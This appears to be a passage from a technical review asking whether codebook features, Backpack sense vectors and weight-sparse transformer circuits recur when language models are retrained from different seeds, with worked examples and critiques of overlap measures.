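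The starting codebook probably affects which codes survive. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a codebook method for language models and warns that starting from randomly sampled vectors can leave dead codes. Starting from the centres of clusters in the data gives better coverage. Tamkin and colleagues saw no benefit from this in their models, though they were not looking at repeatability. *StableVQ* (2026) varies the spread of the initial codes and tracks what percentage the model uses, to test whether codebooks recover from poor starting points. This percentage does not show whether retraining gives the same codes, because two runs could both use every code and still have none in common.

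Active codes can divide up the same information differently. The second MLP codebook's 1,027 active codes outnumber the 786 features described above, so some features must have several codes, or some codes must track something else. The last MLP codebook has only 247 active codes, so some features there must share a code or have none. The sharing does not look random, since Tamkin and colleagues found that when two states activate the same code, the model tends to make similar predictions after both. All runs face the same prediction task, so they might well merge the same states. It is harder to see why they would split a state the same way, unless the split also helps prediction.

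With k = 1, fitting a codebook resembles k-means, a method that sorts data points into K clusters. It alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points, which reduces

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

where the xᵢ are the points and the cⱼ are the centres. As von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, explains, k-means generally stops at a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve even if a better one exists elsewhere. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) shows that different starting centres sometimes lead to the same solution and sometimes to different ones.

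Even if every run found the best solution, some instability would remain. Suppose the data form four equally good clumps and K is five. One clump has to be split, and small differences in the sample can determine which. But if one clump is much larger than the rest, splitting it is clearly best, so every run does. Von Luxburg also gives the reverse case, where K is two and the data have three clumps. If two of the clumps are close together, every run merges them. The result is stable even though K is wrong, so a code that always recurs could still combine two distinct things.

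Unlike k-means, a codebook model can leave surplus codes unused, its activations change during training, and it is also trained to predict text. The prediction loss may favour some of the solutions that are equally good under the k-means objective.

### Comparing two runs on the state machine

With k = 1, each codebook assigns every token position to exactly one code, so it sorts the positions into groups. Two runs can be compared by their groups, whatever the codes' numbers or vectors. Suppose four states occur four times each, and two runs assign their codes like this:

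| State | Codes in run A | Codes in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A7 four times | B3 four times |
| 40 | A2 twice, A9 twice | B8 four times |
| 59 | A4 four times | B5 four times |
| 83 | A1 four times | B5 four times |

The best one-to-one matching pairs A7 with B3, A2 with B8, and A4 with B5. It accounts for 10 of the 16 positions, so the mismatch is 37.5% and the runs look quite different.

Another approach is to take every pair of positions and ask whether each run gives them the same code. Of the 120 pairs, run A puts 20 together, run B puts 40 together, and 20 are together in both. Another 80 are apart in both, so the runs agree on 100 of the 120 pairs. This proportion, 0.83, is the Rand index. It is misleading when there are many groups, because most pairs are apart whatever happens. Two random groupings into 100 equal groups would agree on about 98% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index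 corrects for this:

(together in both − expected) / (average of the two runs − expected)

We would expect 20 × 40 / 120 = 6.7 pairs to be together in both runs by chance, so the index is (20 − 6.7) / (30 − 6.7) = 0.57, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The same counts also show how the runs differ. Every pair that run A puts together is also together in run B, but only half of run B's pairs are together in run A. So run A's codes subdivide run B's. If the runs had grouped the states in unrelated ways, both proportions would be low. Because the true states are known, we can also tell that run A split state 40 while run B merged states 59 and 83. On ordinary text, we could tell that run A's codes were finer, but not which run was closer to the real categories.

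The language models have k = 8, so each codebook assigns eight codes to every token, and the codes don't divide the token positions into separate groups. To compare training runs, one would correlate the codes' on/off patterns and match the codes one by one.

### Evidence from other discrete codes

The closest work to a seed comparison is a study of short binary codes for whole documents. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) took a pretrained model's vectors for 127,600 news articles and trained a small network to compress each vector into 16 bits, with about six switched on. They trained the network from three seeds on the same vectors, so only the compression changed.

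Iacus and Qi then matched the bits one to one, allowing for reversed bits, and scored each pair by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated bits and 1 for bits that carry the same information. The average was 0.16 to 0.17. Two bits that are each on half the time would get this score if they agreed on about 74% of articles, compared with 50% by chance. When they grouped articles with identical 16-bit codes, the adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.15 to 0.18. Codes from different seeds were about equally useful for prediction.

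This is good evidence that making units discrete does not by itself make them repeatable, but codebook features may be more repeatable than Iacus and Qi's bits. Their training objective pushes every bit to be on for about 37% of articles, and there are many ways to divide the news into broad, overlapping groups of that size. A codebook with 10,000 codes can have one code for a single state and another for names starting with B, and such narrow features might be easier to find again.

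Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, raise a more basic doubt about what codes mean. They studied an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game, using a learned model of how the game world changes. The agent compresses each game image into a combination of codes from a 512-entry codebook. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights influential parts of an image, to find the region associated with each code. They then cropped out those regions and used a separate image-recognition network to measure how similar each code's crops were.

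For most codes, the crops were barely more alike than randomly chosen ones. A handful consistently picked out things like stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory. Some pairs of codes had a clearer meaning when they occurred together, but each of the two most closely linked pairs appeared in only about 0.1% of observations. Eaton and colleagues conclude that codes are inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique, and that a codebook alone is not enough to make a model interpretable.

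The study examined a single trained agent, so "inconsistent" means that one code covers unrelated things, not that codes change between seeds. The measurements are also rather indirect. About 90% of the Grad-CAM maps were blank and had to be dropped, and the network that compared the crops was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, rather than on the game.

Eaton and colleagues suspect that the codes are unclear because the model only has to reconstruct the whole image from all its codes, and each code can draw on information from anywhere in the image. The model doesn't have to give grass its own code. Language models face a milder version of this problem, since attention lets a position draw on all the earlier text and the training loss rewards good predictions whether or not the codes are tidy. With k = 1, the model has little room to spread a feature over combinations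 of codes within one codebook, but with k = 8 on hundreds of attention heads it has plenty. If many combinations work equally well, training with different seeds could easily produce different ones, most likely in the large models, where many codes were already hard to read.

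## Do Backpack models give the same sense vectors again?

Researchers have retrained Backpack models from several seeds, but they compared only how well the models predict text, so nobody knows whether retraining produces the same sense vectors. This should be easier to check for sense vectors than for neurons or codes, because a sense vector translates exactly into scores for the words in the vocabulary, and two runs with the same tokenizer share that vocabulary. But two Backpacks can make identical predictions with different sense vectors, so a simple comparison of the vectors could miss that the models are equivalent.

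### How a Backpack predicts the next word

If each word x (strictly, each token) has k sense vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, the weighted sum behind a Backpack's prediction at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here j runs over the words up to position i, l runs over the senses, and αₗᵢⱼ is a non-negative weight that depends on the context. Each candidate next word w has an output vector e_w and gets the score e_w · oᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary transformer computes the weights and can influence the prediction only through them.

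Suppose the text so far is "old bank" and there are two candidates, "loan" with output vector (1, 0) and "erosion" with (0, 1). In this invented model, k = 2:

| Word | Sense 1 | Weight | Sense 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| bank | (3, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 2) | 0.5 |

The weighted sum is 0.2(1, 0) + 0.8(3, 0) + 0.5(0, 1) + 0.5(0, 2) = (2.6, 1.5). So "loan" scores 2.6 and "erosion" scores 1.5, which gives probabilities of 75% and 25%.

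### What the senses do in the 2023 model

Hewitt and colleagues' main model has 16 senses per word and 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. They trained it on 52 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Its perplexity was 20.1, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer, so the readable senses added parameters without worsening perplexity. In smaller models with shorter training, going from 1 sense per word to 4, 16 and 64 lowered perplexity from about 38.5 to 29.3, 26.0 and 24.0.

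Hewitt and colleagues interpreted a sense by listing the next words it scores highest. They found that a sense number tends to have the same role for many words. Sense 3 continues a phrase ("pizza" gives "cutter", "interest" gives "rate"), sense 12 gives related words ("quickly" gives "quick" and "fast"), and sense 14 gives the objects of verbs ("build" gives "bridges"). For many profession nouns, sense 10 carries gender stereotypes. Removing it from those nouns reduced the average bias ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. This ratio is the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", divided by the probability of the other, so 1 would be unbiased.

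The senses also capture similarity between words. The cosines between words' sense 12 vectors correlated at 0.522 with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999. Word vectors from GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, reached 0.492. Sense 14 did best on a similar test for verbs, with 0.502 compared to GPT-J's 0.374.

Chen and Kim's *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford student project that Hewitt mentored, found that sense 5 of "the" makes plural verbs less likely, and that turning it up or down shifts the model towards singular or plural verbs. When Chen and Kim took the weights from sentences like "the authors laugh and smile" and used them in the matching singular sentences, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20 cases, although the subject was still "author". The switch was much rarer with other sentence types. Still, a retrained model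 could have the same sense vectors and use them differently, so a full comparison should include the weights on a shared text.

### The vocabulary as a shared coordinate system

As with an ordinary residual stream, one can rotate a Backpack's vectors without changing its predictions. But the sense vectors and output vectors rotate together, so every score e_w · C(x)ₗ stays the same. With the GPT-2 tokenizer that Hewitt and colleagues used, each sense vector has 50,257 scores, one per token, in the same order in every run.

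The same method only partly describes an ordinary neuron, because later layers also process its output. In a Backpack, the sense vectors affect the output only through the weighted sum, so the scores describe every effect a sense can have on a prediction.

Matching the senses is also unusually simple. Renumbering them the same way for every word leaves the predictions unchanged. But swapping senses 3 and 10 for "bank" alone would generally change the output, because the transformer computes different weights for the two senses. There are 16! possible orderings, about 21 trillion, but a single ordering pairs all of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors. One could correlate each sense in run A with each sense in run B, using the scores for all words, and apply one-to-one matching to the resulting 16 × 16 table. The correlations between unmatched senses would show how similar two senses look when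 they have different roles.

The weights also remove ambiguity about a sense's scale and sign. Hewitt and colleagues say in a footnote that the weights for each sense sum to one over the text, so one can't double a sense's vectors and halve its weights, as one can with a ReLU neuron. One also can't flip a sense's sign, because that would require negative weights.

### Identical predictions from different senses

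The rule that weights sum to one creates a freedom of its own. Take any vector v, add it to sense 1 of every word in the vocabulary, and subtract it from sense 2 of every word. The output changes by

v Σⱼ α₁ᵢⱼ − v Σⱼ α₂ᵢⱼ = v − v = 0

This holds in every context, whatever the weights are. With k senses, one can choose k − 1 such vectors freely. In the "old bank" model, v = (−3, 3) gives:

| Word | Sense 1 before | Sense 1 after | Sense 2 before | Sense 2 after |
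|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | (1, 0) | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) |
| bank | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (3, −1) |

With the same weights, the sum is still (2.6, 1.5). But sense 1 of "bank" now favours "erosion" instead of "loan", and the cosine between its old and new vectors is 0. Someone reading the two models would give this sense different labels, even though the models make identical predictions.

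The problem also affects how much of a prediction one attributes to each word. In the original version, "bank" contributes 0.8(3, 0) + 0.5(0, 2) = (2.4, 1.0), which favours "loan". After the shift it contributes (1.5, 1.9), which favours "erosion". Scores on similarity tests can also change, because adding the same vector to every word changes the cosines between words. The 0.522 for sense 12 therefore depends partly on where this model put its offsets.

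The remedy is to centre each sense by subtracting its average over the vocabulary. In both versions above, sense 1 then becomes (−1, 0) for "old" and (1, 0) for "bank", and sense 2 becomes (0, −0.5) for "old" and (0, 0.5) for "bank". Centring removes the averages, but their sum, (2, 1.5) in both versions, is also well defined and can be compared separately. One should also subtract each sense vector's mean score over the candidate next words, because the softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores.

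Retrained models may not differ much in their offsets. A bias in the last layer of the network that produces the senses could create an offset, but weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, could keep it small. Some newer Backpacks also normalise each sense vector, which fixes its length and so rules out most shifts. But centring takes almost no computation, and without it a low similarity between two runs would be hard to interpret.

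### Can senses also be mixed?

If two senses always receive the same weights, only their sum affects the output. Any amount of a word's sense 1 could then move to its sense 2, and the amount could differ from word to word instead of being constant. The two senses could therefore be interpreted only together.

Two senses are unlikely to have exactly equal weights in a trained model, but nearly equal weights are plausible. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that senses may specialise partly because the network learns to give similar weights to senses with similar roles. If so, training can most easily rearrange content among the senses that look most alike. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, point out that when the context is a single word, every sense of that word has a weight of 1, so the prediction fixes only the sum of its senses. Longer contexts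 have to determine how the sum is divided.

Sense vectors can in principle be mixed even when the two senses have different weights. In the "old bank" example, we can replace sense 2's weights with the average of the two senses' weights, 0.35 on "old" and 0.65 on "bank". To compensate, we then replace every word's sense 1 vector, C₁, with C₁ − C₂ and its sense 2 vector, C₂, with 2C₂. The output is still (2.6, 1.5), and the new weights are still positive and sum to one.

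However, the model stays unchanged only if the new weights equal that average in every context. A Backpack computes each sense's weights with a single softmax, which generally cannot produce an average of two softmaxes. Exact mixing should therefore be rare, whereas the offsets are always available. A flexible transformer could still come close to exact mixing, and two training runs need only reach similar losses.

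An experiment by Skianis and colleagues gives some idea of whether training finds such alternatives. They built a task with two-word inputs in which the output had to be 1.5 times the first word's direction minus 0.5 times the second's. A Backpack's weights can't be negative, so it needs at least two senses to do this, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. With two senses, training didn't find that solution, and the error stayed at 0.275. The error fell to 0.092 with 4 senses and to 0.002 with 16.

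So training won't necessarily reach an equivalent arrangement just because one exists. But with 16 senses, the number in the main 2023 model, training does produce senses that cancel, and there are presumably many ways for them to do so. These errors are averages over three seeds, and Skianis and colleagues don't report whether the senses had the same roles in all three runs.

If no single sense in run B matches sense 12 in run A, the regression test for shared subspaces could show whether mixing is the reason. The test would predict sense 12's centred scores from all 16 senses in run B, using the same combination of senses for every word.

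### Which roles turn up in other Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues tested only one trained model at their main size, and they say it is incidental that gender ended up in sense 10. The closest thing to a second run is a Backpack of a different size or one trained on a different language.

Chen and Kim report that sense 44 in a 64-sense model plays the same role in gender bias as sense 10 in the 16-sense model. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained Backpacks that treat each Chinese character as a token. In these models, sense 10 completes two-character words, much as sense 3 continues phrases in English, and sense 12 gives characters with related meanings. Sense 12 also gives related words in English, but with 16 senses, a given role has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same number again. Among the Chinese models, sense 14 was best for word similarity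 in the 27-million-parameter model and sense 9 was best in the 134-million-parameter one.

This suggests that some broad roles recur under different sense numbers, although the people who labelled the Chinese senses already knew the English roles. The evidence is less convincing for gender. Removing sense 15 from the character for "arms" reduced the bias ratio for "soldier" from 58 to 21, but for "police" sense 3 also mattered, and Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information is spread over several senses. Every model has some sense that is the most gendered, so finding one in each model is little evidence of a recurring role unless that sense accounts for most of the effect.

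The contents of senses may also change with the design. Skianis and colleagues compared an ordinary Backpack with a version that allows negative weights, trained on the same data. The new version had one sense of "rock" for the mineral and another for the music, while the two most relevant senses in the ordinary version each blended both meanings. In the ordinary version, 6 of the 16 senses each correlated above 0.6 with human ratings of word relatedness. With that much overlap, matching senses one-to-one could easily be ambiguous.

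### What researchers have compared

Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, come closest to comparing senses between models. They adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish, then compared the senses of English words with those of their translations. For each word they calculated the cosines between all pairs of its senses, and checked whether the same pairs were close together in both languages. The rank correlation was 0.25 to 0.30 with their method, which trains the model to align translations, and 0.16 to 0.21 with ordinary further training. This similarity is modest given that every model started from the same English senses, but the change of language could explain much of the difference. Models trained from new seeds would share a language but not a starting point, so we can't predict from this result how similar their senses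 would be.

Another approach leaves an ordinary model frozen and adds sense vectors alongside it. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, did this with three base models. All three were about equally good at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, with F1 scores of 64.5 to 65.0, but Cruz and Aji didn't match the senses across the models. Like Iacus and Qi's binary codes, the senses could be equally useful and still differ.

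Cruz and Aji also tried converting an existing model into a true Backpack, but perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. This rules out building Backpacks from the PolyPythias models, although one could start from those models with codebooks. A proper seed comparison of Backpacks therefore requires training each one from scratch.

Skianis and colleagues have already trained ordinary Backpacks, and their version with negative weights, from three seeds at both 70 million and 170 million parameters. At the smaller size, the ordinary Backpacks' perplexity averaged 24.60, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They don't report comparing the senses across seeds. All the training in their study took roughly a week on one GPU, so compute is not much of an obstacle to comparing the senses of small Backpacks.

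## Do weight-sparse transformers rebuild the same circuits?

Researchers have compared the insides of retrained models for only one of the four designs, weight-sparse transformers. Sheng and Fu trained models from three seeds at each of five sparsity levels and measured how much the models' circuits overlap. The overlap was moderate, but their measure ignores which neurons are involved, and they don't report how much overlap to expect by chance. Their models are also far less sparse than the ones Gao and colleagues found readable, and nobody appears to have compared circuits between seeds in models as sparse as Gao's.

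### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues train a GPT-2-style transformer on Python code using the AdamW optimiser. After each update, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, for example, only 0.9 and −1.1 would remain from a matrix holding 0.9, −0.2, 0.05, 0.1, −1.1 and 0.3. All weights are allowed at the start of training, and the limit then falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

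A weight at zero still receives a gradient, but it starts each step from zero, so it can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore different patterns of connections more efficiently. Connections that survive early on by luck may therefore remain, which is one reason to expect different seeds to produce different circuits.

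### From a trained model to a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections for a person to read, so Gao and colleagues studied one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they pruned the model to a circuit made of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector), or a place where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

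Pruning gives each node i its own number τᵢ and keeps the node only if τᵢ is above zero. A dropped node stays frozen at its average activation over the training text. The model's own weights don't change. An optimiser adjusts only the τ values, to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. Keeping or dropping a node is all or nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues replace it with the slope of a smooth curve, much as codebook training copies a gradient past the choice of codes. They then look for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

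The τ values start from random noise, and the result also depends on settings such as c. To find good settings, Gao and colleagues run 256 prunings for each model-task pair.

The paper's main result is that, averaged over tasks, circuits from a weight-sparse model had roughly 16 times fewer edges than circuits from a dense model that predicts text equally well. This held at every target loss tested. Smaller circuits are easier to compare between seeds, but we can't tell from their size whether they would match.

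### The circuit that closes a string

The clearest example is the circuit for closing quotes, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals in the residual stream. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote-type signal, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
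2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the quote-type signal from there. A positive copy makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative copy makes it predict a single one.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the string has ten tokens, the detector is 1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the final token's query is 5. The head's attention score is then 5 at the opening quote and 0 at the other nine tokens, so the softmax puts e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the weight on the opening quote. The head writes about +0.94 if the quote-type signal there is +1, and about −0.94 if it is −1.

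The query in the real circuit is nearly constant too. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training text, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so the neurons and channels could have other functions too. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across the training text. Someone looking for this circuit in a retrained model should therefore compare how its nodes behave on ordinary code as well as on the task.

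### Why sparse weights limit rotation

Rotating an ordinary transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves its outputs unchanged. Doing the same to a weight-sparse model would break its limit on nonzero weights. In the earlier two-channel example, a 45-degree rotation gave a neuron two connections instead of one. With 2,048 channels, the usual width in these models, a typical rotation would connect every neuron to every channel. Training would then set nearly all those weights back to zero, leaving a different model.

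Renumbering the channels or flipping a channel's sign is still possible, because neither adds connections. Two other choices by Gao and colleagues tie the model to particular channels. They use RMSNorm, which leaves a zero channel at zero, whereas LayerNorm would shift it by subtracting the mean. They also keep only the largest quarter of the values that each block reads or writes, and which values are largest depends on the choice of axes.

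Researchers can therefore compare residual channels in these models one by one, as they can with neurons. The comparison has to allow for flipped signs, because a retrained quote-type channel could just as easily be positive for single quotes as for double quotes.

Sparsity doesn't rule out every rotation, though, and a simplified version of the quote circuit shows why. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, one of the circuit's two neurons responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes. There are at least two ways to pass their signals to the attention head:

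| The two channels hold | Weights from neurons to channels | Weights from channels to the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "any quote" and "which type" | 4 (each neuron writes to both) | 2 (the key reads one, the value reads the other) | 6 |
| "double" and "single" | 2 (each neuron writes to one) | 4 (the key and the value each read both) | 6 |

The two versions differ by a rotation of 45 degrees (plus a reflection), and they use the same number of weights. If nothing else in the model used these channels, the limit on weights would not make training favor either version. Models trained from two different seeds could then learn the same neurons and algorithm but have no individual channel in common.

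### Indirect signs that circuits recur

Gao and colleagues don't compare circuits between seeds, but three of their results are relevant to the question. The most direct evidence comes from *bridges*, their method for relating a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. The sparse model has to predict text, keep its activations translatable, and work when part of the computation runs in the dense model.

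One of these bridged models, which has four layers, closes strings with a circuit that Gao and colleagues describe as qualitatively similar to the one above. It too has a channel for quote type. When they moved that channel from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote.

This is some evidence that the algorithm recurs, since the two sparse models come from separate training runs. But it is only one circuit, from a task that Gao and colleagues had picked for closer study because it looked simple. They already knew what to look for, and any model that closes strings correctly has to carry the quote type forward somehow. The bridged model also learned partly by imitating a dense model, so the two runs differed in more than their seed. Gao and colleagues trained a second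 bridged model on the same dense model, but used it to study a different task. Comparing the two bridged models' quote circuits would have been closer to a proper test.

The second result is that dense and sparse models largely predict the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. This is similarity of behaviour, the loosest of the five degrees of sameness. A rare variable name is hard to predict however a model works, so two models with nothing in common internally could still have correlated losses.

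The third is more specific. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing nested lists that estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. If the circuit works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. An unusual mistake that both kinds of model make is better evidence of a shared algorithm than a shared success, although other ways of tracking depth might also fail on long lists.

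Most later work hasn't retrained these models. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), for example, uses a sparse model that OpenAI released, without changing its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models, limiting how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. In their main model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer are active for each token, and a median of 12 neurons is enough to reproduce a prediction. The 35 models differ in width and in the number of active neurons, but they all share one seed and one data order, so comparing them can't show what a new seed does.

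### Three seeds at five levels of sparsity

Sheng and Fu did train from several seeds. Their models have eight layers and 415.7 million parameters, counting the ones held at zero. They work on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The model is given some known facts and a goal, and predicts the next command. If it has proofs of p and q and the goal is "p and q", the right command joins the two proofs. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule, and the other five combine rules. A program generates the examples, varying the names and irrelevant facts but keeping the rules fixed.

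The researchers trained a dense model and models with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of their weights set to zero, using three random seeds for each. They used supervised training first, then reinforcement learning. Average accuracy after both stages was between 94% and 99% at every sparsity level, so failed training is unlikely to explain much of the difference between circuits.

To compare circuits, Sheng and Fu sort connections into groups. A group contains all the circuit's connections that are in the same layer, join the same types of component, and have the same relation to the circuits for simpler tasks. One group, for example, holds the first-layer connections from MLP neurons to the channels they write, where both ends also belong to a single-rule circuit. They add up the importance scores within each group, take the ten highest-scoring groups in each model, and compute the Jaccard index.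 Each figure below is the average over the three possible pairs of seeds:

| Weights at zero | Groups of connections, solved examples | Groups of connections, near misses | Attention heads, solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (dense) | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.563 |
| 25% | 0.411 | 0.421 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.868 |
| 75% | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.788 |
| 90% | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.953 |

For the groups of connections, an index of 0.363 means that two models share a little over five of their top ten groups, and 0.549 means that they share about seven. Several problems make it hard to conclude from this difference that moderate sparsity makes circuits more repeatable.

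First, the groups don't identify individual neurons. Suppose the circuit in one run uses neurons 12 and 900 in the first layer, and the circuit in another run uses neurons 3,000 and 7,000 for something entirely different. Their connections still fall into the same group if they are of the same type and have the same relation to the simpler tasks. This makes runs easier to compare, because the numbering of the neurons doesn't matter and nobody has to match them. But a score of 1 would show only that two circuits have a similar layout.

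The scores also lack a chance baseline. As the earlier example with pools of 1,024 and 13 units showed, the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on how many items there are to choose from. Sheng and Fu do give baselines for other pairs of models:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Dense and 75% sparse, four layers, supervised training only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
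| One 75%-sparse model, extracted twice | 0.78–0.80 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Two seeds, 75% sparse | 0.549 | not reported |

These baselines come from more than one method, and some of the comparisons use different extraction code, so none of them can be applied directly to the last row. Still, chance ranges from about 0.16 to 0.77 in this table, so the score of 0.549 could be far above chance or no better than it.

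The four-layer row shows that a rise in overlap can be misleading. After supervised training only, dense and 75%-sparse models had an overlap of about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four, but the overlap expected by chance rose just as much. A higher chance level may also explain the rise in overlap between seeds from 0.363 to 0.549. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the overlap expected by chance was about 0.60 for the dense model and about 0.76 for the 75%-sparse one, a gap nearly as large as the rise between seeds.

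At 75% sparsity, two extractions from the same model overlapped only 0.03 to 0.04 more than chance. With overlap this close to chance even within one model, the measure has little power to detect whether two seeds share a circuit. Comparing the order of the groups worked much better, with agreement of 0.86 to 0.88 against about 0.40 by chance, but Sheng and Fu don't report that measure across seeds.

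Even without these problems, the pattern would be hard to interpret. Overlap increases as sparsity rises to 75%, then falls almost to the level of the dense models at 90% sparsity. Each level has three seeds, so its average comes from three pairs of models, and one unusual run affects two of them.

The models are also much denser than the ones that Gao and colleagues study. They have 2,048 residual channels, and with 90% of weights at zero, a neuron still reads about 205 of them on average. If only 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero, it would read about two, or slightly more under a rule that protects a neuron's last few connections. The circuits are correspondingly large. In a related set of models covering all five sparsity levels, the pruning method closest to that of Gao and colleagues kept about 42,000 nodes on average, compared with 12 in the quote circuit. So even a well-measured overlap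 at 90% sparsity would be weak evidence about circuits small enough to draw by hand.

Sheng and Fu also give an example that is easier to interpret, although it compares a dense model with a 75%-sparse one rather than two models trained from different seeds. Both models use similar steps to solve a proof that combines "and" with "or". They read the facts, select some of them through attention, write the result to the residual stream, and use later MLP layers to raise the score of the right command. The models seem to implement the same algorithm with different components, though this description is general enough that many transformers would probably fit it.

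### Why the attention-head scores are unsafe

The scores for attention heads are much higher, reaching 0.953 at 90% sparsity. That would mean two models trained from different seeds share nearly all of their ten most important heads.

There is good reason to doubt this even before examining the method. Sheng and Fu identify a head by its layer and number, and head numbers are as arbitrary as neuron numbers. With 1,024 heads to choose from, the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.005.

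The tied scores described earlier probably explain the overlap, since a fixed rule for breaking ties favours the same head numbers in every model. Ties are common because a head's score is only a count of the selected connections that pass through it. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap between the dense and 75%-sparse models fell from 0.666 to 0.028 on solved examples and from 0.554 to 0.027 on near misses.

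They didn't repeat this check on pairs of seeds, but those pairs use the same rule for ties. In a separate analysis they scored heads by the influence of their weights, which produced no ties at the cut-off. The overlap between the dense and the 75%-sparse model was then 0.006, about what chance would give.

Two models could contain exactly the same heads, numbered differently, and still score close to zero, so that low figure doesn't show that the heads do different things, either. The ten most influential individual weights didn't overlap at all, but different numbering could explain that too. Testing whether the heads recur would require matching them by what they attend to and what they write.

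### Pruning one model a hundred times

An independent replication of Gao and colleagues' work shows how much circuits from the same model can differ when only the pruning changes.

The replication's author trained weight-sparse models on simple short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, consistent with the original result. On the third task, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

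One of the tasks uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers back to Leo. The full model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the two names had different genders, and 81% of the time when they had the same gender. The author pruned it using only sentences whose names had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can do equally well by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender.

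The author pruned this one model 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the examples. Seventy-seven runs reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model succeeds on most such sentences, so it can't be relying on the shortcut alone, yet pruning often found only the shortcut.

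Extraction noise can therefore be mistaken for seed variation. If half the prunings of a model produced the good circuit and half produced the shortcut, two prunings of that model would disagree half the time. Someone who pruned two retrained models once each, and got the good circuit from one and the shortcut from the other, might conclude that the models had learned different methods, even if both contained the same mixture of the two.

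Pruning could also make two models look more alike than they are. The author invented a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on it, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. A genuine pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10. But if pruning can assemble a circuit for something a model doesn't do, it might assemble similar circuits from two models that work differently. In some other circuits, pruning changed what nodes responded to. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned one.

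The author concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The results may also overstate the problem for the original circuits, because the author set dropped nodes to zero instead of to their average. This usually gave much smaller circuits, but the author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, even if that meant using about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. All 100 runs also used the same tuned settings, so they may be less independent than they look, since a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected them all.

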